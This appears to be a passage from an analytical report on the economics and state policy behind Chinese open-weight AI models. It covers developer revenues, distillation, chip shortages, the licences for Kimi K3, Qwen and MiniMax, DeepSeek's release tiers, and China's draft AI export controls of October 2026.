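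Downloads changed more slowly. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most-downloaded model of its size in May 2026. Meta's models also remained the base of about a tenth of new derivatives, even though Meta had released few new models. Programs keep downloading a model that works, and their developers have little reason to replace it. But Meta gains little from this, because it earns nothing from those downloads and cannot change the copies.

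The experiences of individual companies also suggest that switching is manageable. Crivello said that Lindy would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices. Harvey moved from three American suppliers to a Chinese base model, and it can reuse its training examples and legal tests on another model. It would have to pay for a new training run and check the results, but it will probably have to do this anyway whenever it wants a better base model. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

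Companies that build on Chinese weights depend on somebody publishing the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Cursor and Harvey would keep the models they have, but their products would gradually fall behind the leaders'. In December 2026 they could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. That gap would hurt a company competing with OpenAI on difficult coding work, but many companies that summarise documents might not notice it. The dependence would become much more serious if the American alternatives disappeared.

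A follower can also have influence without being able to cut anyone off. Developers may learn its tools and formats, or pass on the political slant of its models' answers without noticing. If its models run best on its own chips, users may buy those too. Hugging Face reports that Chinese developers now release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, although most models on the site are still optimized for Nvidia's.

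Customers who use Qwen through Alibaba Cloud, unlike those who download it, rely on Alibaba's servers, prices and permission, much as foreign customers of Anthropic relied on that company's in June. They can move to another host only if Alibaba has published the model they use. Chinese developers themselves rely on an American company for downloads, since Hugging Face is the main site for open models. In August Nolan noted reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

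## What release costs and earns the followers

Followers can keep undercutting the leaders only if someone pays for their next models. A company that publishes its weights can still sell API access, subscriptions, installation on a customer's own machines, or products other than models. Chinese developers sell all of these, and in 2026 several also began asking hosting providers to pay them.

### Alibaba and the laboratories

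Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its cloud business, which earns far more than the laboratories that mainly sell models. Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) puts the cloud division's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at 41.6 billion yuan (about $6.2 billion), up 38 percent from a year earlier.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's cloud division | First quarter of 2026 | $6.2 billion | Cloud services, including $1.3 billion from AI products |
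| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | about $140 million | 86.5% from its API and developer platform |
| Moonshot | Mid-June 2026 | run rate above $300 million a year | More than 70% from its API |
| MiniMax | 2025 | $79 million | More than 70% from outside China |

The figures for Zhipu and Moonshot come from TMTPost's *免费的代价*, and those for MiniMax come from Tech Growth, a blog that summarises the company's annual report. DeepSeek is missing because it is private and doesn't publish accounts.

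Alibaba's AI products brought in more than nine times as much revenue in three months as Zhipu's whole business did in six. But Alibaba doesn't say how much of this revenue came from Qwen and how much from customers running other developers' models on its servers. So the accounts show that Alibaba can afford to give models away, but not that doing so is profitable.

The laboratories are growing quickly, and Zhipu has also changed what it sells. In 2025 it earned 724 million yuan, nearly three quarters of it from installing models on customers' own machines, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its API and developer platform alone earned 825 million yuan. TMTPost puts the API's run rate at $1 billion a year in early July and $1.6 billion by the end of August. These figures need some caution. A run rate of $1 billion a year is $83 million a month, but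 the API averaged only about $20 million a month from January to June, so both can be right only if sales rose sharply towards the end of that period.

MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 25.4 percent in 2025, having been negative two years earlier. On revenue of $79 million, that left about $20 million for research, training and everything else, roughly a tenth of the estimated computing cost of training Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

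Investors therefore pay for much of what these laboratories give away, and state subsidies may cover some of it. Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in July. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion, with Tencent's backing. But investors can change their minds, as they showed when Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares fell after the Kimi K3 announcement.

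### What distillation saves

A follower can spend less on training through distillation, which means training its model on worked answers generated by the leaders' models. Otherwise it would have to pay experts to write the answers or let its own model find them by trial and error.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

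Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these people have a stake in how much distillation is thought to matter, as does Anthropic.

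Nobody has established how much money distillation saves, and Taboga treats both its effectiveness and its cost as unresolved. A rough calculation shows why it is tempting. If the 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost $800,000 at $25 per million tokens. Paying people $10 per answer to write 1 percent of them would cost twice as much.

But these answers replace only part of the work, since a developer must first train a base model on an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for R1 covers only that stage. It put the cost of the later stage, in which the model learned to reason by trial and error, at $294,000. If those figures are right, distillation could save very little computing in the later stage. It could save much more on research, because a follower that copies a working method doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed. DeepSeek's figures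 leave out earlier research, so we can't use them to estimate that saving.

### Using other companies' chips

American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese laboratory can get, even if it has the money to buy more. The shortage forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers days after it announced Kimi K3. Kyle Chan argued in Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use other companies' servers.

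Releasing a model's weights can be worthwhile for a laboratory that has too few chips to meet demand. Suppose it can serve 100 units of work, but customers want 300. Each unit sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to serve. If the model is closed, the laboratory earns a margin of $50 and turns away two thirds of the demand. If it publishes the weights and hosting providers serve the other 200 units, a 30 percent share of their sales would bring it another $60 without more chips. Without that share, its margin stays at $50, but the model gets three times as many users.

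If the laboratory had enough chips to serve all 300 units itself, it would earn $150 by keeping the model closed, instead of $110 with the hosting providers' help. When chips are scarce, a release costs the laboratory little because it gives up customers it couldn't have served anyway.

Other companies did take on much of the work of running Kimi K3. TMTPost counts more than ten outside channels for the model, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, and says several of them bought their own chips to run it. But the pause in subscriptions can't have caused the release, since Moonshot had promised the weights when it announced the model. Scarcity also doesn't explain why Moonshot let everyone download the weights, since it could have supplied them privately to a few cloud companies, much as Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon. A public release spares Moonshot those negotiations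 and reaches people who want to run or adapt the model themselves.

This motive could weaken as China makes more of its own chips, because a laboratory that can serve its customers on domestic chips has less need of American servers. MiniMax subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and serves the model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026). In August Zhipu offered a new model free and anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, and Chinese chips handled all the traffic from more than 500,000 users.

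### Kimi K3's licence, clause by clause

A hosting provider that runs a free model on its own chips keeps the revenue. Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 did little to change this. Willison notes that its only addition to the standard MIT terms required very large products to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, published in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, goes further.

It begins by letting anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, subject to these conditions:

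1. The user must keep the copyright notice and obey the law.
2. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if two things are true. It or an affiliate must run a "Model as a Service" business, which gives outsiders access to a model with real control over what goes into it. And the company and its affiliates must together have earned more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.
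3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
4. Clauses 2 and 3 don't apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

A start-up that earned $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to models, would run the kind of business that clause 2 describes, but it would owe Moonshot nothing because it would be below the threshold. It would need an agreement if it grew to $21 million or a large company bought it.

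A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue that already sells access to models needs an agreement even if it has made no money from Kimi K3. Clause 2 covers "any commercial purpose", so the company would also need an agreement to use the model in its own shopping assistant. Its employees can still use K3 internally without one.

Banks and law firms that run K3 for their own staff are exempt. Harvey, which built its legal model Tenet on K3, probably falls outside clause 2, because the definition excludes finished products that use a model only within particular features. Harvey would still have to display K3's name if Tenet's monthly revenue passed $20 million.

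Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The threshold affects fewer companies in China, where SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. The clause is therefore aimed mainly at large American and Chinese cloud companies.

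The licence doesn't set a price. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report relayed by Huxiu. None of the three cloud companies confirmed the terms. TMTPost explains why such a deal is difficult. A large customer may buy K3 as one small part of a discounted contract for many services, so it is hard to say how much of the payment is for the model. Moonshot would also want to check how many tokens the cloud company sold, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

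Some smaller deals exist. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot and said paid partnerships include help running the model and early access to the next one. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing deal in July. Neither company has said how much it pays.

A revenue share would also make the model more expensive to use. In the earlier example, a hosting provider whose hardware costs $2 per million tokens would have to charge at least $2.86 to cover that cost after paying a 30 percent share. Moonshot would gain income for its next model, but its current one would undercut the leaders by less.

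### Qwen, MiniMax and the MIT licence

In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had published a model of its top "Max" class. The licence requires hosting providers and makers of "AI work assistants", meaning products mainly for coding or office work, to get Alibaba's permission once their revenue, including that of affiliates, passes $50 million over 12 months. Huxiu points out that the definition gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A coding company such as Cursor would therefore need permission above that threshold, although Moonshot's clause 2 probably wouldn't apply to it.

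Alibaba also left some features out of the download. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The paid cloud version can also read images, answer without reasoning and use built-in tools. A smaller model from the same generation, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Two weeks later Alibaba tightened its terms again. Its licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has no revenue threshold for hosting providers and companies that offer work assistants, so even a tiny start-up in either business must ask permission before using the model commercially.

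MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, loosening its licence terms. In April, its M2.7 licence banned all commercial use without written permission. By June, its M3 licence required permission only when the products and services using the model earned more than $20 million a year. Sellers below that threshold have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send one notice. A giant cloud company could therefore start hosting M3 without permission and ask only once that service passed the threshold, whereas with K3 it would have to negotiate first.

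| Model | Hosting start-up with $19 million in revenue | Large cloud company that starts hosting it | A company's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No agreement needed | Separate agreement | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No agreement needed | Separate agreement | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Separate agreement | Separate agreement | Exempt |
| MiniMax M3 | Label and notice | Label and notice, then permission above $20 million from the service | No clear exemption |
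| DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed |

Software companies such as MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp tightened their licences after cloud companies began selling their open-source products as services. Chinese developers have also loosened their terms when they wanted more users. In 2023 Alibaba required very large users of Qwen to apply for permission, but it later moved many models to Apache 2.0. A follower with a restrictive licence loses some users if a competitor offers a similar model under MIT terms, so these conditions may change again.

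### Higher prices for free models

DeepSeek has raised the price of its own service instead of charging hosting providers. On 13 August it published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and raised its API's peak price for output from 6 yuan to 27 yuan (about $4) per million tokens. Xinhua reports that peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, and that the price is half as much at other times. The off-peak price is still more than twice the old price.

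DeepSeek's schedule of peak rates suggests that it is short of chips at busy times. A programmer who works nine to five in New York uses the service while it is night in Beijing, so they never pay the peak rate. DeepSeek can then sell foreign customers chip time that would otherwise go unused.

Under the MIT licence, any hosting provider can sell V4-Pro for less than DeepSeek does. Leaked notes from an investor meeting quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that other companies can't match its costs. Lower costs may have kept others from undercutting the old price. But at the new price of 27 yuan, a provider could have much higher costs than DeepSeek and still undercut it, as Huxiu also suggests. The price increase can last only if customers value DeepSeek's speed and reliability, or if the other providers are short of chips too.

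Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and use still grew by 400 percent. If the increase applied evenly to all its sales, revenue rose about ninefold. The release of GLM-5 in February may help explain the growth in use, as may AI agents, which were using many more tokens everywhere. A follower whose model is in demand evidently doesn't have to keep its prices as low as possible.

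Zhipu still gives a lot away to find new customers. It paid for the whole Ox Alpha trial, which ran to 13 million sessions. It then revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, published it under the MIT licence and priced its API at a tenth of the larger GLM-5.3's. TMTPost describes this as spending money now to get users into the habit of using Zhipu's models. The habit may not last, since developers have moved quickly from one open model to the next.

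### Flagships that stay closed

Chinese developers no longer routinely release the weights of their strongest models. Alibaba had kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes, before it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported on 16 November that the next flagship was available only through Alibaba's own services. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Sol, so a follower can undercut a leader without releasing weights. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models, including one from the Qwen4 family in December.

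MiniMax launched M4 through its API on 3 December. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company says it will release the weights after safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. The same week, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for a model's online service and the release of its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek can release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. A model that matches or exceeds that open-weight model needs further analysis and approval. In the highest tier, where capabilities reach the global frontier, DeepSeek won't release the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

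Under this policy, DeepSeek can publish freely while it is behind but has to be more careful as it catches up. It would have a commercial incentive to do the same, because a stronger model earns more when it is closed. We can't tell from the policy alone which motive matters more. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights for safety reasons but sells access to it cheaply through its API, both motives would lead to the same result.

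Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026), after first selling the model only through its API. A period as the only seller and a licence that large hosting providers have to negotiate may be enough to make a release worthwhile for a company short of chips.

Meta's move from Llama to the closed Muse Spark suggests that even a large, profitable company may stop releasing its model weights. Meta makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it could give them away more easily than Moonshot can. But Llama's downloads brought Meta no direct revenue and helped Chinese laboratories catch up. That would be a good reason to stop, though it may not have been Meta's reason.

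Whether at least one capable developer keeps publishing matters more to the leaders than whether any particular follower does. Qwen took over from Llama, Moonshot published a stronger model within weeks of Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. A company that stops publishing can protect its own sales, but another follower can still give away a model that competes with that company and the leaders.

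## What Chinese state documents and actions show about strategy

The Chinese government partly determines whether the country's capable developers keep publishing their models, since it could subsidize unprofitable releases or forbid profitable ones. It has praised open source in policy documents since 2017, and President Xi Jinping did so again in July 2026. But by then officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the strongest models, and in October the commerce ministry published draft export rules.

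### Three accounts of the state's role

There are three common accounts of how the government is involved in open-weight releases:

- Direction: the government wants weights published as part of a national strategy, and companies carry it out.
- Endorsement: companies began publishing for their own reasons, and the government took up the cause once it had succeeded.
- Conditional support: the government welcomes releases up to some level of capability and restricts models above it.

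| Account | Timing | Subsidies | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Official targets for publishing come before the main releases | Money depends on publishing weights | Companies publish them even when selling access would earn more |
| Endorsement | Official praise follows commercial success | Support goes to AI in general, open or closed | Each company decides for itself |
| Conditional support | Restrictions appear as the models catch up | Support for weaker models continues | Officials review or block releases |

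More than one account can be right, since a government could first endorse a practice that companies had started and later limit it.

### Open source in the plans

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase Xi used in July, "open source and openness", to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The plan's drafters were thinking of shared software and research. They can't have meant giving away language models, because Google researchers had published the design behind today's models only days before the plan.

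China's support for open-source software predates its AI plans. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, traces it to the early 2000s, when the Chinese government funded Red Flag Linux to replace Microsoft Windows. In 2020 technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to promote open-source work. Huawei contributed to OpenHarmony, an operating system intended to displace Google's Android. These efforts were meant to make China less dependent on foreign software, which is a different aim from reducing the revenue of foreign AI companies.

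The main current policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. Luong reports that it also prioritizes building an open-source AI ecosystem. One method, according to Stanford HAI, is to encourage academic organizations to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess performance. This might lead academics to publish models, but it doesn't require companies such as Alibaba to do so.

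The draft 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the emphasis on open development. Luong quotes its call to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" through agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text. In Chinese policy, "general" AI means systems with broad abilities, not necessarily ones that match or exceed people. The draft also calls for valuable practical uses to drive improvements in models. Getting factories and hospitals to use AI is evidently a high priority, and open weights are one way to achieve that.

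Chinese state plans mentioned open source before the models were released, which fits the view that the state directed the releases, but the plans were too general to explain them. Luong, using data from Epoch AI, counted more open than closed Chinese models in 2023. DeepSeek received major political recognition only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a symposium. In July 2025 Li said that China would "actively promote" open-source AI, Seed Daily reported. Baidu had opened its Ernie 4.5 models the month before, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models. Stanford HAI attributes such changes partly to competitive pressure from the success of other open models.

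Baidu's history counts against the view that the state directs companies to publish their weights. The company kept its models closed for years while national plans promoted open source. Four months after Xi's speech, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. If there is a general instruction to publish, large companies seem free to ignore it.

### Where the public money goes

Luong describes extensive public support for AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. The government subsidizes customers' use of models through APIs and buys licences for trained models, since Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. The local governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI.

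Most of this money would help a closed model just as much. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running any model, and API subsidies help any company that sells access, whether or not it publishes its weights. The local funds for open-source projects come closest to what the direction account predicts, but they amount to millions, which is little compared with the more than $3.5 billion Moonshot raised from investors in July 2026. Subsidies also don't always work. Data centres in the three regions with cheap power were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

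According to Stanford HAI, which draws on research by the policy institutes RAND and MERICS, China's national and local governments have helped AI companies in various ways. They have supported open-weight models mainly by creating favourable conditions rather than by subsidizing the developers directly. The state educated the engineers, funded university research and helped build computing centres. It is also a customer, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had put versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

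DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University, and its investors include state entities. Both publish their weights under the permissive MIT licence, so state ownership doesn't seem to be why Chinese developers publish them.

Luong suggests that state funding and policy support correspond with the growth in releases. In the Epoch AI data, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, more than tenfold, while the number of American ones rose from 213 to 622, less than threefold. But China started from a much smaller number, and American developers added more models over the period, 409 compared with 305. Both countries also had a boom after ChatGPT, and the counts don't show how much of China's growth came from that boom and how much from policy.

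### The two loops

Luong's main argument is about what China gets from open models, whoever decided to publish them. It describes two feedback loops.

The first is digital. A developer publishes a model, other people adapt it, and developers use what they learn from the results to build better models. DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both adapted Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, so neither had to pay for the initial training. DeepSeek trained one to imitate the reasoning of its own R1 model. ByteDance adapted another to write descriptions of videos, and in late 2025 the result was the most-downloaded model on Hugging Face among those with more than three billion parameters.

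The second loop runs through the physical economy:

1. A factory downloads a small model and fine-tunes it on pictures from its own production line.
2. Cameras and sensors on the line record what the model gets right and wrong.
3. Engineers use these records, which nobody could collect from the internet, to improve the model.
4. The better model can do more jobs, which produce more records.

Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong whose cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Small models connect the two loops. Luong cites Nvidia researchers' estimate that small models cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as frontier models for many routine steps of an agent's work. They also need less advanced chips, so American export controls do little to stop the second loop. China has more factories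 than any other country. Since 2023, its companies have also been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets.

This is a plausible reason for the state to like open models, but the evidence for the loops is uneven. The digital loop clearly exists, though it isn't confined to China. Cursor and Harvey used Kimi's weights to build American products, and American laboratories can read Chinese technical reports as easily as Chinese laboratories can. The follower state benefits more than the leader only if its companies learn faster from the shared work or learn things they don't share.

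The physical loop could give China that kind of private advantage, but the Guangdong factory's pictures improve only the factory's own model unless somebody shares them with Alibaba or DeepSeek. In April 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, complained that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and that this held back its models. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, so even large companies can't freely pool what they have. The $140,000 saving shows that one factory's system was useful, but it doesn't show that the benefits compound across an economy.

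The physical loop also does not require the weights to be available abroad. The government could ask developers to supply Chinese factories privately while foreigners paid for API access. Publishing the weights is simpler and lets small companies experiment without asking permission, but the state could stop their release abroad and still keep much of the industrial benefit.

Wide use within China is also less certain than the argument implies. Luong cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, although Microsoft had weaker data for China. A RAND study found that American models received 93 percent of worldwide visits to leading language models' websites in August 2025. These figures show that publishing many models had not yet made China the leader in everyday use, but they don't refute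 the physical loop because they cover people using chatbots and websites, not machines in factories.

### Chip limits as another explanation

Some observers think the releases are mostly a response to the chip shortage that kept Moonshot from serving all its customers. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups need the same scarce chips to train their next models. They also need investors and staff, and they saw from DeepSeek's fame how a release could attract both.

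The chip shortage also affected the design of the models. Many Chinese developers use an architecture called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. Stanford HAI interprets the popularity of such designs as an adaptation to American export controls, and companies short of chips had reason to adapt without instructions from Beijing.

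This explanation fits the timing better than a master plan does, since Chinese open releases multiplied after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. It works less well for Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, and for small models, which can run on a laptop and need little server capacity. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity.

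State strategy is hard to separate from companies' responses to the chip shortage, because the shortage gives the state a motive as well. Chinese diplomats contrast their country's open models with American export controls and closed services. A company might publish a model because it lacks chips, and the government might then present the release as generosity towards poorer countries.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

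Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, one day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. His speech was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026), which suggests that much of the intended audience was abroad.

Xi made four observations about AI, according to the official summary (gov.cn, 2026). In the first, on openness and cooperation, he called for encouraging open source and sharing. In the second, on risk, he said AI should be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He also urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security or put one country's security above that of others, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls.

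Webster concludes that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance development and security. Chinese leaders routinely ask for both together. Xi called each a condition of the other in 2014, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on both. Xi also ended the July speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with some listeners who took the line about open source as proof that China would keep publishing whatever the risk.

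That reading fits with officials' talks about restricting foreign access to advanced models, which had begun the month before. The speech therefore doesn't show whether the government supports publishing the strongest models. Someone who wanted to restrict a dangerous model could quote the second observation as easily as a supporter of publication could quote the first.

Xi's speech could still affect companies. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, describes speakers using careful language to signal policy that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. The speech would have made it easier for a developer to defend a release to a cautious local official. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, as it had already promised.

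The speech also had a diplomatic use. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global governance. Models that anyone can download make that case more convincing, particularly in countries that can't afford to build their own.

### The ministry's talks with companies

In early July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the frontier. Reuters then reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A later Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), said the talks included unreleased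 models.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and covered both open and closed models. Officials considered options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but they had not made a decision or published a regulation. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, added that Beijing might also control training data and chip designs.

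These were reports of closed meetings, so they show what officials were considering but not what they wanted. Still, a government that wanted every model published would have had little reason to hold the meetings. Trivium China, a research firm, included security risk and the competitiveness of Chinese models among the priorities Beijing was trying to balance.

Even before there is a rule, a foreign company that plans to build on the next Qwen or GLM model has to allow for the possibility that the model's weights will never be released outside China.

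### The draft of 16 October

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Exports of 14 would be banned, and the other 26 would need a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese magazine, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

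- Training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

Exporting models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also require a licence, and exporting models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class, would be prohibited. One of the separate conditions for AI agents would restrict technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, if they finish within twice the time a single agent takes and agree at least 85 percent of the time.

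Luong estimates that training Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 percent of the compute threshold for models, while xAI's Grok 4 used five times the threshold. Chinese developers with few chips may therefore reach 2 trillion parameters before they reach the compute threshold, since a mixture-of-experts model can have many parameters without using them all on each token. Under the ranking condition, a small model could enter the top ten, and any model will eventually drop out as better ones arrive.

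荣 applied the thresholds to four Chinese models:

| Model | Condition it meets | Weights published? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | No exemption for published technology |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |

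The exemption exists because the ministry excludes technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. A company could not escape control simply by publishing, because the ministry has separate rules for the act of publishing. It told Xinhua that exports through open-sourcing would receive automatic licences and could in most cases go ahead as soon as the company reported them. Under the draft, a developer would therefore have to report a new restricted model to the ministry but could still publish it.

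The draft would restrict ordinary services even less. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without the developer needing an export licence. Installing an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company could receive an automatic licence to install the model on its own cloud servers abroad, but not to give a private copy to a foreign cloud company. The draft would thus make it easier for a developer to release a model to the whole world than to license it privately to one foreign buyer.

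That looks odd if the main worry is misuse, but it makes more sense if Beijing also wants to prevent foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies and their private technology. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Foreigners who get a model's published weights still don't get the team or the methods for making the next one.

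The ministry also gives misuse as a reason. In an interview carried by 凤凰网, its spokesperson mentioned AI that writes and alters malicious code, which attackers could use against infrastructure, defence or government systems. The spokesperson also said that officials had consulted major companies beforehand and would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This last promise fits conditional support well, because the restrictions would cover new models as the frontier advances and stop covering older ones.

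### What the draft has changed so far

Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. An open release has no single recipient or destination and often no price, so these requirements seem better suited to ordinary licensing deals.

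Companies have nevertheless used the process for open models. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration rule was in force. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December.

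The draft's treatment of open-weight models is therefore near the mild end of the options that officials discussed in July. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say the draft won't impede international exchange. A state newspaper could be expected to publish that view, but the draft's exemptions support it.

The government can now learn of strong releases in advance and has defined which models count as strong. To stop a release later, officials might only need to replace automatic licences with individual approval. This is the best evidence for conditional support, but it is incomplete because nobody has shown that Beijing used the new rules to block an open release. The endorsement account explains the years up to 2025 better than conditional support does, and the direction account explains little that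 the other two do not.

### What the state gains

Releasing an open-weight model can cut the extra profit that leaders earn because few others can supply something as good. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may enjoy this as a response to American chip controls. The effect looks small so far, since Anthropic's revenue kept rising in 2026.

Open-weight models also bring China foreign users. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Stanford HAI thinks this might also bring Alibaba's cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. Huawei offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa and other African countries. Webster says people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favourably. That effect is hard to measure, and a programmer who downloads Qwen because it is cheap may not think about China.

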